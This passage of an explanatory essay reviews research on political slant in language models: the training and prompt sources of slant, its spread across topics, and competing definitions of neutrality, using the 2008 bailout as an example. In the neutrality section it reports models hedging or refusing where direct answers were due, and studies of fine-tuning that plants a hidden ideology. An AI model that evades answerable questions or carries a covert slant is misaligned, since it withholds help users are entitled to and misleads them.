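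The evidence from OLMo 3 is ambiguous in the same way. The model's political positions pointed in the same direction at every stage of training but became stronger after tuning. Its sample answers included fewer political documents than its pretraining text, but those documents were more one-sided, with significantly stronger positions on five of the eight issues than the pretraining collections combined.

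Newer commercial models tend to have smaller gaps in Lee and colleagues' test. The table compares an earlier and a later model from each developer. Its accuracy figures cover only the 878 findings that matched one side's expectation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Accuracy | Gap | Later model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 65.9% | +13.6 | GPT-5.2 | 70.1% | +10.2 |
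| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2% | +12.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | −3.3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2% | +9.8 | Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | −0.4 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 71.9% | +9.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 76.4% | +1.6 |

Part of this trend may reflect better knowledge, since a model that knows more of the answers guesses less often. But better knowledge cannot explain the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are about equally accurate but have gaps of +10.2 and −3.3 points. That difference presumably comes from how the two companies train their models, but neither has published enough detail to show what in the training causes it. Some of these comparisons also involve models of different sizes.

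### Rewarding truthful answers

A political leaning could also come from training a model to prefer true statements. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, whose scores are used to train chatbots, to prefer true statements to false ones. Most of the statements were about everyday or scientific facts. The reward models tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones, and the larger models did so more strongly. The preference was strong on climate and labour unions, but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

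One explanation for the leaning is that left-leaning statements on some subjects resemble the scientific consensus in the training text. Another is that the underlying models already leaned left and the reward training did not remove this. The leaning varies between subjects, which makes it less likely that rewarding truth produces a uniform ideology.

The contested economic items would allow a clearer test, because each has a published answer. Training that rewards truth should improve accuracy on both sides, and the remaining errors should not lean politically. If the training instead made a model give more wrong pro-government answers, it would be rewarding something other than truth. Most historical what-ifs have no known answer to reward, so this kind of training could affect a model's answers to them only through what it learned from other questions.

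Model size does not consistently explain the results either. Lee and colleagues mention a 2025 study by David Exler and colleagues, *Large Means Left*, which found that models with more parameters agreed more with left-leaning parties. In the Qwen 3 family, however, the accuracy gap narrowed as the models got larger, from 20.3 points at 8 billion parameters to 16.4 at 14 billion and 15.0 at 32 billion.

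### Does a slant spread to unrelated subjects?

Training a model on sample answers about taxation can affect its answer to a what-if about a war only if the slant of those samples spreads to other subjects. Otherwise, the model would have a separate opinion on each subject. Its answers about famous episodes can all lean one way even if no slant spreads, because the text about each episode may lean that way. But a hidden ideology would also affect answers about obscure or invented episodes, and that requires the slant to spread.

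Kai Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that training models on openly political answers about one topic, such as race, can shift their answers on other topics, such as the economy, in the same political direction. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested training material that looks harmless. They had a Claude model answer 200 technical economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. It answered each question from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced viewpoint, in dry academic prose that never mentioned parties or politicians. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

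A language model then scored the copies' answers on other subjects, including history before 1900, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows how far the history answers moved after several kinds of training.

| Training material | Right-leaning version | Left-leaning version |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic style | −0.20 | +0.23 |
| The same economics, chatbot style | −0.12 | +0.18 |
| Practical business and finance advice | −0.16 | +0.16 |
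| Musical taste (country music or hip-hop, for example) | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| Policy explainers published by think tanks | −0.09 | +0.11 |
| Academic economics mixed with as many ordinary chatbot answers | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Academic economics, using the smaller Gemma 3 12B | −0.02 | +0.08 |

This is the most direct evidence that training on one subject can slant a model's treatment of history. The pattern was much the same with three judges from other model families. Graham and colleagues also asked the models to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer to each of ten history questions. The original GPT-4.1 chose the left-coded answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent after right-leaning economics training and 100 percent after left-leaning training.

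Right-leaning arguments do not explain all of the rightward movement. Training on the balanced economics answers also moved the history answers to the right, by 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and by 0.09 for Gemma, and Gemma moved further than it did with the right-leaning set. Both models start slightly left of centre, so if any training on dry economics pulls answers towards the middle of the scale, as it may, the result would look like a move to the right.

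Some of the spread also seems to be simple word association, which is hard to describe as a worldview. For example, models trained on right-leaning economics became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to prefer starboard to port.

The mixed version is more realistic because commercial developers train on many kinds of material. Adding ordinary answers nearly eliminated the rightward shift in answers about history but left almost half of the leftward one. Graham and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4.1 already leans left.

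These scores do not show that what-if answers changed, because a model might describe the French Revolution in more conservative language and still give the same answer about what would have happened if the king had escaped in 1791.

Training that only makes a model's political answers less predictable does not give it a consistent leaning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two copies of a Qwen model, one trained to support coastal teams and the other southern teams. The original model gave almost the same rating every time on eight of nine political questions. The trained copies' ratings varied much more, and some were radical.

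### Political directions inside a model

Studies of models' internal activity suggest how a slant could spread. As a model processes text, it represents each fragment as a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a set of weights for those numbers, which gives a score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here each h is one of the model's internal numbers and each w is its weight. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Junsol Kim, James Evans and Aaron Schein asked models to write as particular members of the American Congress. They found weights whose scores predicted how liberal or conservative each member's voting record was. Pushing the internal numbers along the direction given by such weights made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) takes such directions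 as a sign that ideology is part of a model's internal structure, not only its wording.

A model needs something like this direction to imitate a senator, so its existence does not show that the model uses it to answer an ordinary question. There may also be more than one such direction. The method in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns a separate direction for each political dimension, on the basis that models represent the dimensions separately. If views on economics and war have separate directions, a slant in one need not affect the other.

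Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry a slant from one topic to another. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models on each of six topics, then compared the activity of individual neurons, the model's small computing units. About 4 percent of the neurons, which they called general political neurons, differed strongly between the two versions on all six topics. Less than 1 percent were topic-specific, which in practice meant they differed on some topics but not all six.

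The researchers then copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model as it answered. Its answers moved to the right on every topic. Copying the activity of topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on that topic. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the neurons' activity and observed the result. But the copied activity came from models they had deliberately slanted, so it does not show that an ordinary model relies on these neurons by default.

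Zhang and colleagues also kept the general neurons fixed while training a model on one topic. This reduced the spread to other topics by 20 percent on average, so most of the spread must have happened some other way.

Lee and colleagues ran a narrower internal check on three open models to see whether one solved example in the prompt changed the balance between the pro-government and pro-market answers. They converted each model's internal state just before it answered into probabilities for the two answers. The example had no clear effect in any of the models, on either pro-government or pro-market findings. But with only 89 questions, the test could have missed a moderate effect, and it doesn't show where the models' original tilt came from.

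### The user's influence

A leaning can also come from the prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues found that themes in a persona's description were linked to consistent political shifts, even where the researchers had added no political label. Explicitly right-wing authoritarian descriptions usually had larger effects than left-wing libertarian ones. These prompts told the model whom to play. The study did not test weaker cues, such as a user mentioning that they run a farm before asking about the New Deal.

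*Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) compared political cues in the system prompt with cues in the user prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions, usually from the company that runs the chatbot, and the user prompt is what the user types. The researchers asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Telling a model in the system prompt to take a left or right position, or listing positions on nine topics there, had little effect on most models. Putting four example political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user prompt changed the models' answers substantially, mainly on economics, and adding more examples increased the effect.

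The system prompts gave instructions and the user prompts gave worked examples, so the two differed in form as well as place. Graham and colleagues' results suggest that form matters more. They found similar shifts whether they put examples in the system prompt or in the conversation. In their study too, examples changed a model's politics more coherently than a written description of a persona did.

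Bianchi and colleagues also found a problem with their main result. They reversed the test questions, so that "yes" meant the opposite position. A model that had adopted the user's politics should have changed its answers to match. Instead, most models except Gemma and the GPT-5 models appeared to shift in the wrong political direction. The examples may only have changed how often most models said "yes". When the researchers mixed both forms of the questions, the small GPT-5 models still adapted in all six languages tested, but most others moved only a little, and Llama 3.3-70B hardly moved at all in English.

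A slanted what-if answer may reflect earlier messages in the conversation. Researchers can check for this by repeating the question in a new conversation without political cues. If the leaning remains, those messages were not its only source.

### An experiment that could identify the cause

To find the cause of any leaning in answers to historical what-ifs, researchers could train several copies of the same model and change one part of the training at a time. OLMo 3 would suit this because its training text, tuning data and intermediate versions are public. Each copy would answer the same politically balanced set of what-ifs, including some about obscure or invented episodes.

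Base models follow instructions badly, so researchers could instead compare the probabilities a model gives to two complete sentences, such as "Without American entry, Germany would have won the war" and "Without American entry, Germany would still have lost the war". The same method works on tuned models, so results from before and after tuning would be comparable.

The main experiment would compare copies of a model trained with each combination of two kinds of text and two kinds of tuning. Each number in this invented example shows how many percentage points more often a copy gives left-coded answers than the evidence justifies.

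| | Original tuning answers | Politically balanced tuning answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original training text | 12 | 9 |
| Politically balanced training text | 4 | 1 |

Balancing the text reduces the leaning by 8 points with either kind of tuning, and balancing the tuning reduces it by 3 points with either kind of text. With both balanced, 1 point remains unexplained. If balancing either the text or the tuning alone had reduced the leaning to 1 point, the leaning would depend on the combination of the two, as it might if tuning amplified a slant already in the text.

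Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers could repeat only OLMo 3's late pretraining, which uses about a tenth of the computing. This would probably understate the influence of the text. Researchers would also need several runs of each version, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

To test whether a slant spreads from one subject to what-ifs about another, the researchers could add Graham and colleagues' left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced economics answers to the tuning data for further copies of the model, then ask those copies only about wars and diplomacy. The slant would have spread if the economics answers changed the predicted outcomes of invented wars, and not just the wording of the answers. The researchers could then suppress the model's political direction and ask again. If the leaning disappeared but the answers still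 responded properly to changes in troop numbers or alliances, the model had probably been using that direction to fill gaps in the evidence.

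## What neutrality could mean for a what-if answer

To remove a leaning from a model, developers need to know what a neutral answer would look like. Several ideas of neutrality are reasonable, and they can produce quite different answers to the same question. The American bank bailout of 2008 is a useful example because people still argue about whether it was necessary.

Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Two weeks later, the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue plan by 228 votes to 205, then passed a revised version on 3 October. The Treasury used much of the money to buy shares in banks. Unemployment still reached 10 percent a year later. People who believe that panics spread unless governments stop them will tend to imagine a depression without the rescue, while people who believe that markets correct themselves will tend to imagine a sharp recession and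 a quicker recovery.

### Five rules and the answers they produce

The sample answers here are all invented responses to the question "What would have happened if the United States had not bailed out its banks?"

One rule is to treat mirrored questions alike, so that the answer stays the same whichever party proposed the rescue:

> Unemployment would probably have risen well above 10 percent. More banks would have failed, and the survivors would have cut their lending.

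The best argument for this rule is that researchers can test it without knowing the true answer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality, including a similar rule called uniform neutrality. Under that rule, a model should give about the same answer to a question when the background information changes, such as whether the user lives in a liberal or a conservative state. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) similarly recommends that people look for double standards by imagining the same event with the identities changed.

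But a model can be consistent and still have a strong leaning. It would pass the test if it predicted that every government rescue would succeed, or that every one would fail.

Another rule is to give both sides equal room:

Supporters of the bailout think that without it, more banks would have failed and unemployment would have risen further. Opponents think the recession would have been sharper but shorter, and that banks would have become more careful.

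An answer that presents both arguments lets readers see each one, and the model doesn't have to pick a winner. The main danger is false balance, which makes a weak argument look as strong as a good one. Fisher and colleagues found a clear case when they asked models about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought these questions deserved direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time.

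It is also unclear who the two sides are. In the first House vote on the bailout, 140 Democrats voted for it and 95 against, while 65 Republicans voted for it and 133 against. The sample answer also leaves out critics on the left who wanted the government to take over failing banks or help homeowners instead.

A model could instead report the spread of expert opinion:

> In a survey of 100 economists, 70 thought unemployment would have been much higher, 10 thought it would have been about the same or lower, and 20 were unsure.

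Weighting views by expert support avoids giving a fringe view half the space, and readers can check the survey. None of Fisher and colleagues' eight techniques does this. But the pool of experts may be politically skewed. Suppose three-quarters of the surveyed economists lean left and the rest lean right, and that 80 percent of the left-leaning economists expect much higher unemployment, compared with 40 percent of the right-leaning ones. Overall, 70 percent of those surveyed would expect it, compared with 60 percent of a politically balanced panel.

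Reweighting the panel would help only if politics caused the difference. If the economists who lean left knew more about banking, reweighting would make the result less accurate. Fuchs and colleagues found only a weak link between economists' values and their estimates, so the skew may be small on many questions. The model should still report how many economists were unsure, because that indicates how thin the evidence is.

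A fourth possibility is to state which general belief leads to which answer:

> The answer depends mainly on whether panic spreads from weak banks to sound ones. If it does, unemployment would probably have been much higher. If investors can tell the two apart, fewer banks would have failed, and the survivors might have taken fewer risks later.

This kind of answer states the connecting principle, so readers can see what they would have to believe to accept each outcome. But almost any answer about history depends on something, and a model that always hedges this way is not much use. The sample answer also omits relevant evidence. After Lehman failed, investors pulled money out of money-market funds, including many funds that had lost nothing, which fits the first belief better than the second.

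Finally, a model could decline to answer:

> Nobody can know what would have happened without the bailout. The government did buy shares in many banks, and most later repaid the money.

A refusal contains no claim about the alternative history, and users can easily recognise it. Fisher and colleagues would class this sample as avoidance, because it offers related information instead of an answer. They warn that such information can itself be slanted. In this sample, the fact that most banks repaid the money makes the rescue sound successful.

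Refusal is also hard to apply consistently. Causal claims imply what-ifs, so a model that refuses what-if questions should decline to say whether the bailout worked, or to answer almost any other question about historical causes. If it declines only when the answer would please one particular side, its refusals are biased.

### Which criteria for a good what-if are politically neutral?

Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria let us compare rival what-ifs without asking which party would welcome them. Virmajoki (2020) discusses all six in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the bank question.

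| Criterion | Requirement | Bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify the antecedent and the consequent | Say which support the government withholds, and which outcome is in question by what date |
| Logical consistency | Use connecting principles that are compatible with one another and with the antecedent | Do not assume that a Congress opposed to all rescues would approve a larger one a month later |
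| Historical consistency | Change as few well-established facts as possible | The House rejects the second bill as it did the first |
| Theoretical consistency | Use principles that fit well-established theory | Rely on an accepted account of how bank panics spread |
| Statistical consistency | Use principles that fit well-established statistical patterns | Compare the usual results of earlier banking crises |
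| Projectability | Use principles with implications that other real cases can test | See whether the same principle explains bank failures elsewhere |

Clarity and logical consistency are the most neutral criteria because they apply equally to every conclusion. They can also expose mistakes. The economist Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because people would have developed cars sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that the technology needed for cars would also have made railways possible. Levy uses this as an example of assumptions that conflict with each other.

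Virmajoki thinks the requirement can go too far. If bacteria double every hour, a culture that started with 1,000 cells cannot have 8,000 after two hours. But we can still say that if it had, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. Similarly, a what-if about Congress refusing the bailout can be useful even if Congress was very unlikely to refuse.

Historical consistency, also called the minimal-rewrite rule, can favour one side even though it sounds neutral. A failed rescue vote in October 2008 changes little history, but it tests the free-market argument under the worst conditions, after the banks have already taken the risks. The best free-market argument is that banks would have taken fewer risks in the years before the crisis if they had never expected a rescue. That requires a much larger change to history, as does the left-wing suggestion that stricter regulation would have prevented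 the crisis.

Levy adds a criterion of temporal proximity, preferring consequences that follow soon after the change. This makes sense because errors build up along a chain. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 33 percent chance. But the expected harm from refusing a bailout comes within weeks, while the expected benefit, more careful banking, takes years. A rule favouring short chains therefore tends to help supporters of the bailout, though nobody designed it to.

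Political disagreements arise most easily over what counts as "well-established" in the theoretical and statistical criteria. A supporter of the bailout might compare 2008 with the American bank failures of the early 1930s, while an opponent might choose the depression of 1920–21, which ended fairly quickly without a large rescue. Levy, who points out that international relations has very few established laws, would accept documents and case studies where statistical evidence is lacking.

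Virmajoki recounts that Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite what-ifs. Virmajoki is not disturbed, and would map the possible histories that each theory allows. This approach resembles the rule of stating which belief leads to which answer, and it has the same weakness if nobody compares the theories with evidence.

Projectability makes that comparison possible, because both sides have to accept tests on cases they did not choose. But they can often explain away a bad result. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, and the government protected domestic depositors but not most foreign creditors. The economy shrank and then recovered. Opponents of bailouts can cite the recovery, while supporters can attribute it to the weaker currency and controls on moving money abroad. Virmajoki describes the general problem, which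 is that a prediction may fail because of the principle or because of some other assumption needed to make the prediction.

### How the companies define neutrality

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) combines several of the five rules. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts for each topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

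- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing political questions without a valid reason

Answers therefore score better on the test when they give room to both sides, and most refusals lose marks. The test also includes a form of mirrored treatment, since OpenAI wants the facts, reasoning and coverage to stay neutral however slanted the question is.

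It is less clear how the test would treat a direct answer to the bank question. A grader who regards "unemployment would have been much higher" as a factual judgement may score the answer well, while one who thinks the free-market prediction is also legitimate would find it one-sided. The definition does not specify how much evidence a view needs to count as legitimate.

On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models. Strongly worded liberal prompts pulled answers away from neutrality more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure includes the many conversations unrelated to politics, so it doesn't show how often political answers are slanted.

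Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses mirrored treatment as its main standard. The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair approached a topic from opposing political perspectives, for example by asking about Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

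| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers acknowledging opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97 percent, and GPT-5 scored 89 percent. The table shows that the rules can give very different results for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated 94 percent of the pairs evenly but acknowledged the other side in only 35 percent of its answers. The low rate of acknowledgment is not necessarily a fault, because many prompts asked for a persuasive case. A model can write equally strong arguments for and against the bailout without mentioning objections in either.

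Equal strength is a questionable goal when the evidence is unequal. If records from 2008 support one prediction much better than the other, a model can make the two essays equally strong only by weakening one or padding the other. Anthropic partly allows for this by asking Claude to be accurate, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Someone still has to decide whether there is a consensus, just as someone has to decide which views are "legitimate" in OpenAI's sense.

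Differences between the companies' models are hard to interpret because Anthropic ran its own models with instructions asking for even-handedness but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. It acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the results. As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

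Other researchers view refusals more favourably. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots on two political quizzes. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, which Brookings counted as a safeguard against politicisation. Models could lose points for such refusals on the companies' tests, although a model has a better reason to refuse a quiz about its own preferences than a question about the bank bailout. Brookings also criticises the companies for not publishing enough about how they developed their tests, and calls for a shared standard that outsiders can check.

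### Slant as readers see it

Researchers can also let readers judge what counts as neutral. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers' slant. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats saw one in models from seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased, rated their quality higher and trusted them more.

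Agreement between Republicans and Democrats makes it less likely that the ratings reflect only one party's suspicions. But readers can judge how an answer sounds more easily than whether it is right. Words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" appeared more often in the answers people considered neutral. Training models on such ratings might make them hedge more, even where the evidence is clear. Hall acknowledges that people may perceive a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted.

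The Washington Post used the same set of questions but counted arguments instead of asking readers for ratings. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes how the newspaper limited each answer to 30 words, and a reporter marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post published the results in June 2026. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

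| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers, and Claude did in 57 percent. Arya's score is surprising because Gab markets it as conservative. The newspaper asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable. However, OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce one-sided answers from Gemini.

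This test comes closest to the rule of equal room and shares its main weakness. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for resources, which counted towards its balance. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so presenting both sides would make established facts look like opinions.

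The word limit matters too. Anthropic said that people rarely use Claude this way and that it normally has more room for context. The sample answer about supporters and opponents of the bailout, which is exactly 30 words long, would count as balanced but contains no evidence about either prediction. The limit shows which arguments a model mentions when it has little space, but it discourages the explanation a good what-if answer needs.

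### The American government's definition

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer truthfully and give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". They must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, as it is for most large historical what-ifs. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into their answers.

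The truth-seeking principle would allow a one-sided answer to the bank question if the evidence supported it. The neutrality principle is harder to apply because it bans intentional judgements, and a leaning that comes from a model's training text may be unintentional. The ban might not cover such a leaning, even if users receive the same slanted answer as they would from an intentional one.

The order's examples would also do badly on a mirrored test. Brookings notes that the order's broad definition of ideological bias includes "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". The American left uses these ideas more than the right does, and the order names no comparable right-wing doctrine. A company that followed the examples closely could remove the left's assumptions from its model and leave the right's in place.

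On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued a memo by its director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo tells companies seeking federal contracts to measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting companies evaluate their own models and for applying little scrutiny to existing contracts. If companies can choose their own test, they can pick the rule of neutrality on which their model does best.

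### Equal distance or the evidence?

Most of these definitions mix two ideas that can conflict. One is that a neutral answer stays equally far from the parties, and the other is that it follows the evidence even if the result favours one of them.

The case for equal distance is partly about trust. Judgements about evidence can be political, as when research teams with opposing views on immigration drew different conclusions from the same data. Few people want a company's engineers to decide such disputes for millions of users. Hall also told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views. But Fisher and colleagues cite other studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their views.

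If a neutral answer must be equally distant from both parties' claims, either party can shift it by changing its own claim. Suppose one party claims that unemployment would have reached 12 percent without the bailout and the other claims 10 percent. If the first party raises its claim to 20 percent, the midpoint rises from 11 to 15 percent, even though there is no new evidence. Fisher and colleagues add that the middle is also a political position, and that taking no position tends to help whoever is already stronger.

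Following the evidence avoids rewarding exaggeration, but it can lead to conclusions that one party dislikes. Levy describes a study by the political scientist Frank Harvey of whether the United States would have invaded Iraq if Al Gore had won the 2000 election. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence. He concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too, an answer many Democrats would dislike. To reject it, a critic should show that the opposite what-if fits the same records better, which is how Levy thinks researchers should compare rival counterfactuals.

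Many political questions can be split between the two views. Hall distinguishes questions with known factual answers from those where people must add their values to the facts. A model can follow the evidence on the speed of light and present several positions on the death penalty. But a what-if about the bailout belongs to neither group. The question is about causes, so people's values should not change the answer, which nobody knows.

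A small calculation with invented numbers shows why following the evidence may not be enough. Suppose that without the bailout, the chance of a depression was 90 percent if panic spreads to sound banks and 30 percent if it does not. The overall chance is then:

chance of depression = w × 90% + (1 − w) × 30%

Here w is the probability that panic spreads. Giving both beliefs equal room suggests a w of 0.5, which makes the chance of depression 60 percent. If 80 percent of economists believe that panic spreads, and the model uses that share as w, the chance is 78 percent. An answer that states which belief leads to which result gives both figures, 90 percent if panic spreads and 30 percent if it doesn't, and lets the reader choose w. Mirrored treatment requires only that w stay the same when the parties change places.

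Now suppose the withdrawals from money-market funds were twice as likely if panic spreads as if it doesn't. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, a w of 0.5 rises to 0.67, and the chance of depression rises from 60 to 70 percent. This increase favours supporters of the bailout, but the evidence justifies it. Someone who started with a w of 0.2 would put the chance of depression at 50 percent after updating, and someone who started at 0.8 would put it at 83 percent. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they still disagree because they started with different general commitments and the record of 2008 contains too little evidence to bring them to agreement.

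A neutral model needs a starting probability for each theory before it weighs the evidence, and the instruction to follow the evidence doesn't supply one. Starting at 0.5 treats the theories equally only if someone has divided the possibilities into two. With three theories of bank panics, equal weights would start each at one third and give a different answer.

User settings raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that personal settings change how ChatGPT communicates facts, not the facts themselves. Fisher and colleagues discuss a more radical option, reflective neutrality, in which the model adopts each user's leaning. A free-market user would read that the economy would have recovered sooner without the bailout, while a supporter of government intervention would read that it would have fallen into a depression. Both might like their answers, but the answers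 wouldn't help them understand why they disagree.

A model could instead use different rules for different parts of the same answer:

> Without the bailout, more banks would probably have failed within months, because investors were already pulling money out of funds that had lost nothing. How high unemployment would have gone is less certain. Whether banks would be safer today depends on whether the fear of failure makes bankers more careful, and we cannot tell from 2008 whether it does.

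The answer's first sentence follows the available evidence, and its last sentence states which belief matters where there is little evidence. A grader who wanted equal space for both sides would still mark the answer down, because its only firm prediction favours supporters of the bailout. Economists could challenge that prediction by showing that withdrawals had already stopped before the rescue, or that the government's other measures would have saved the banks anyway.
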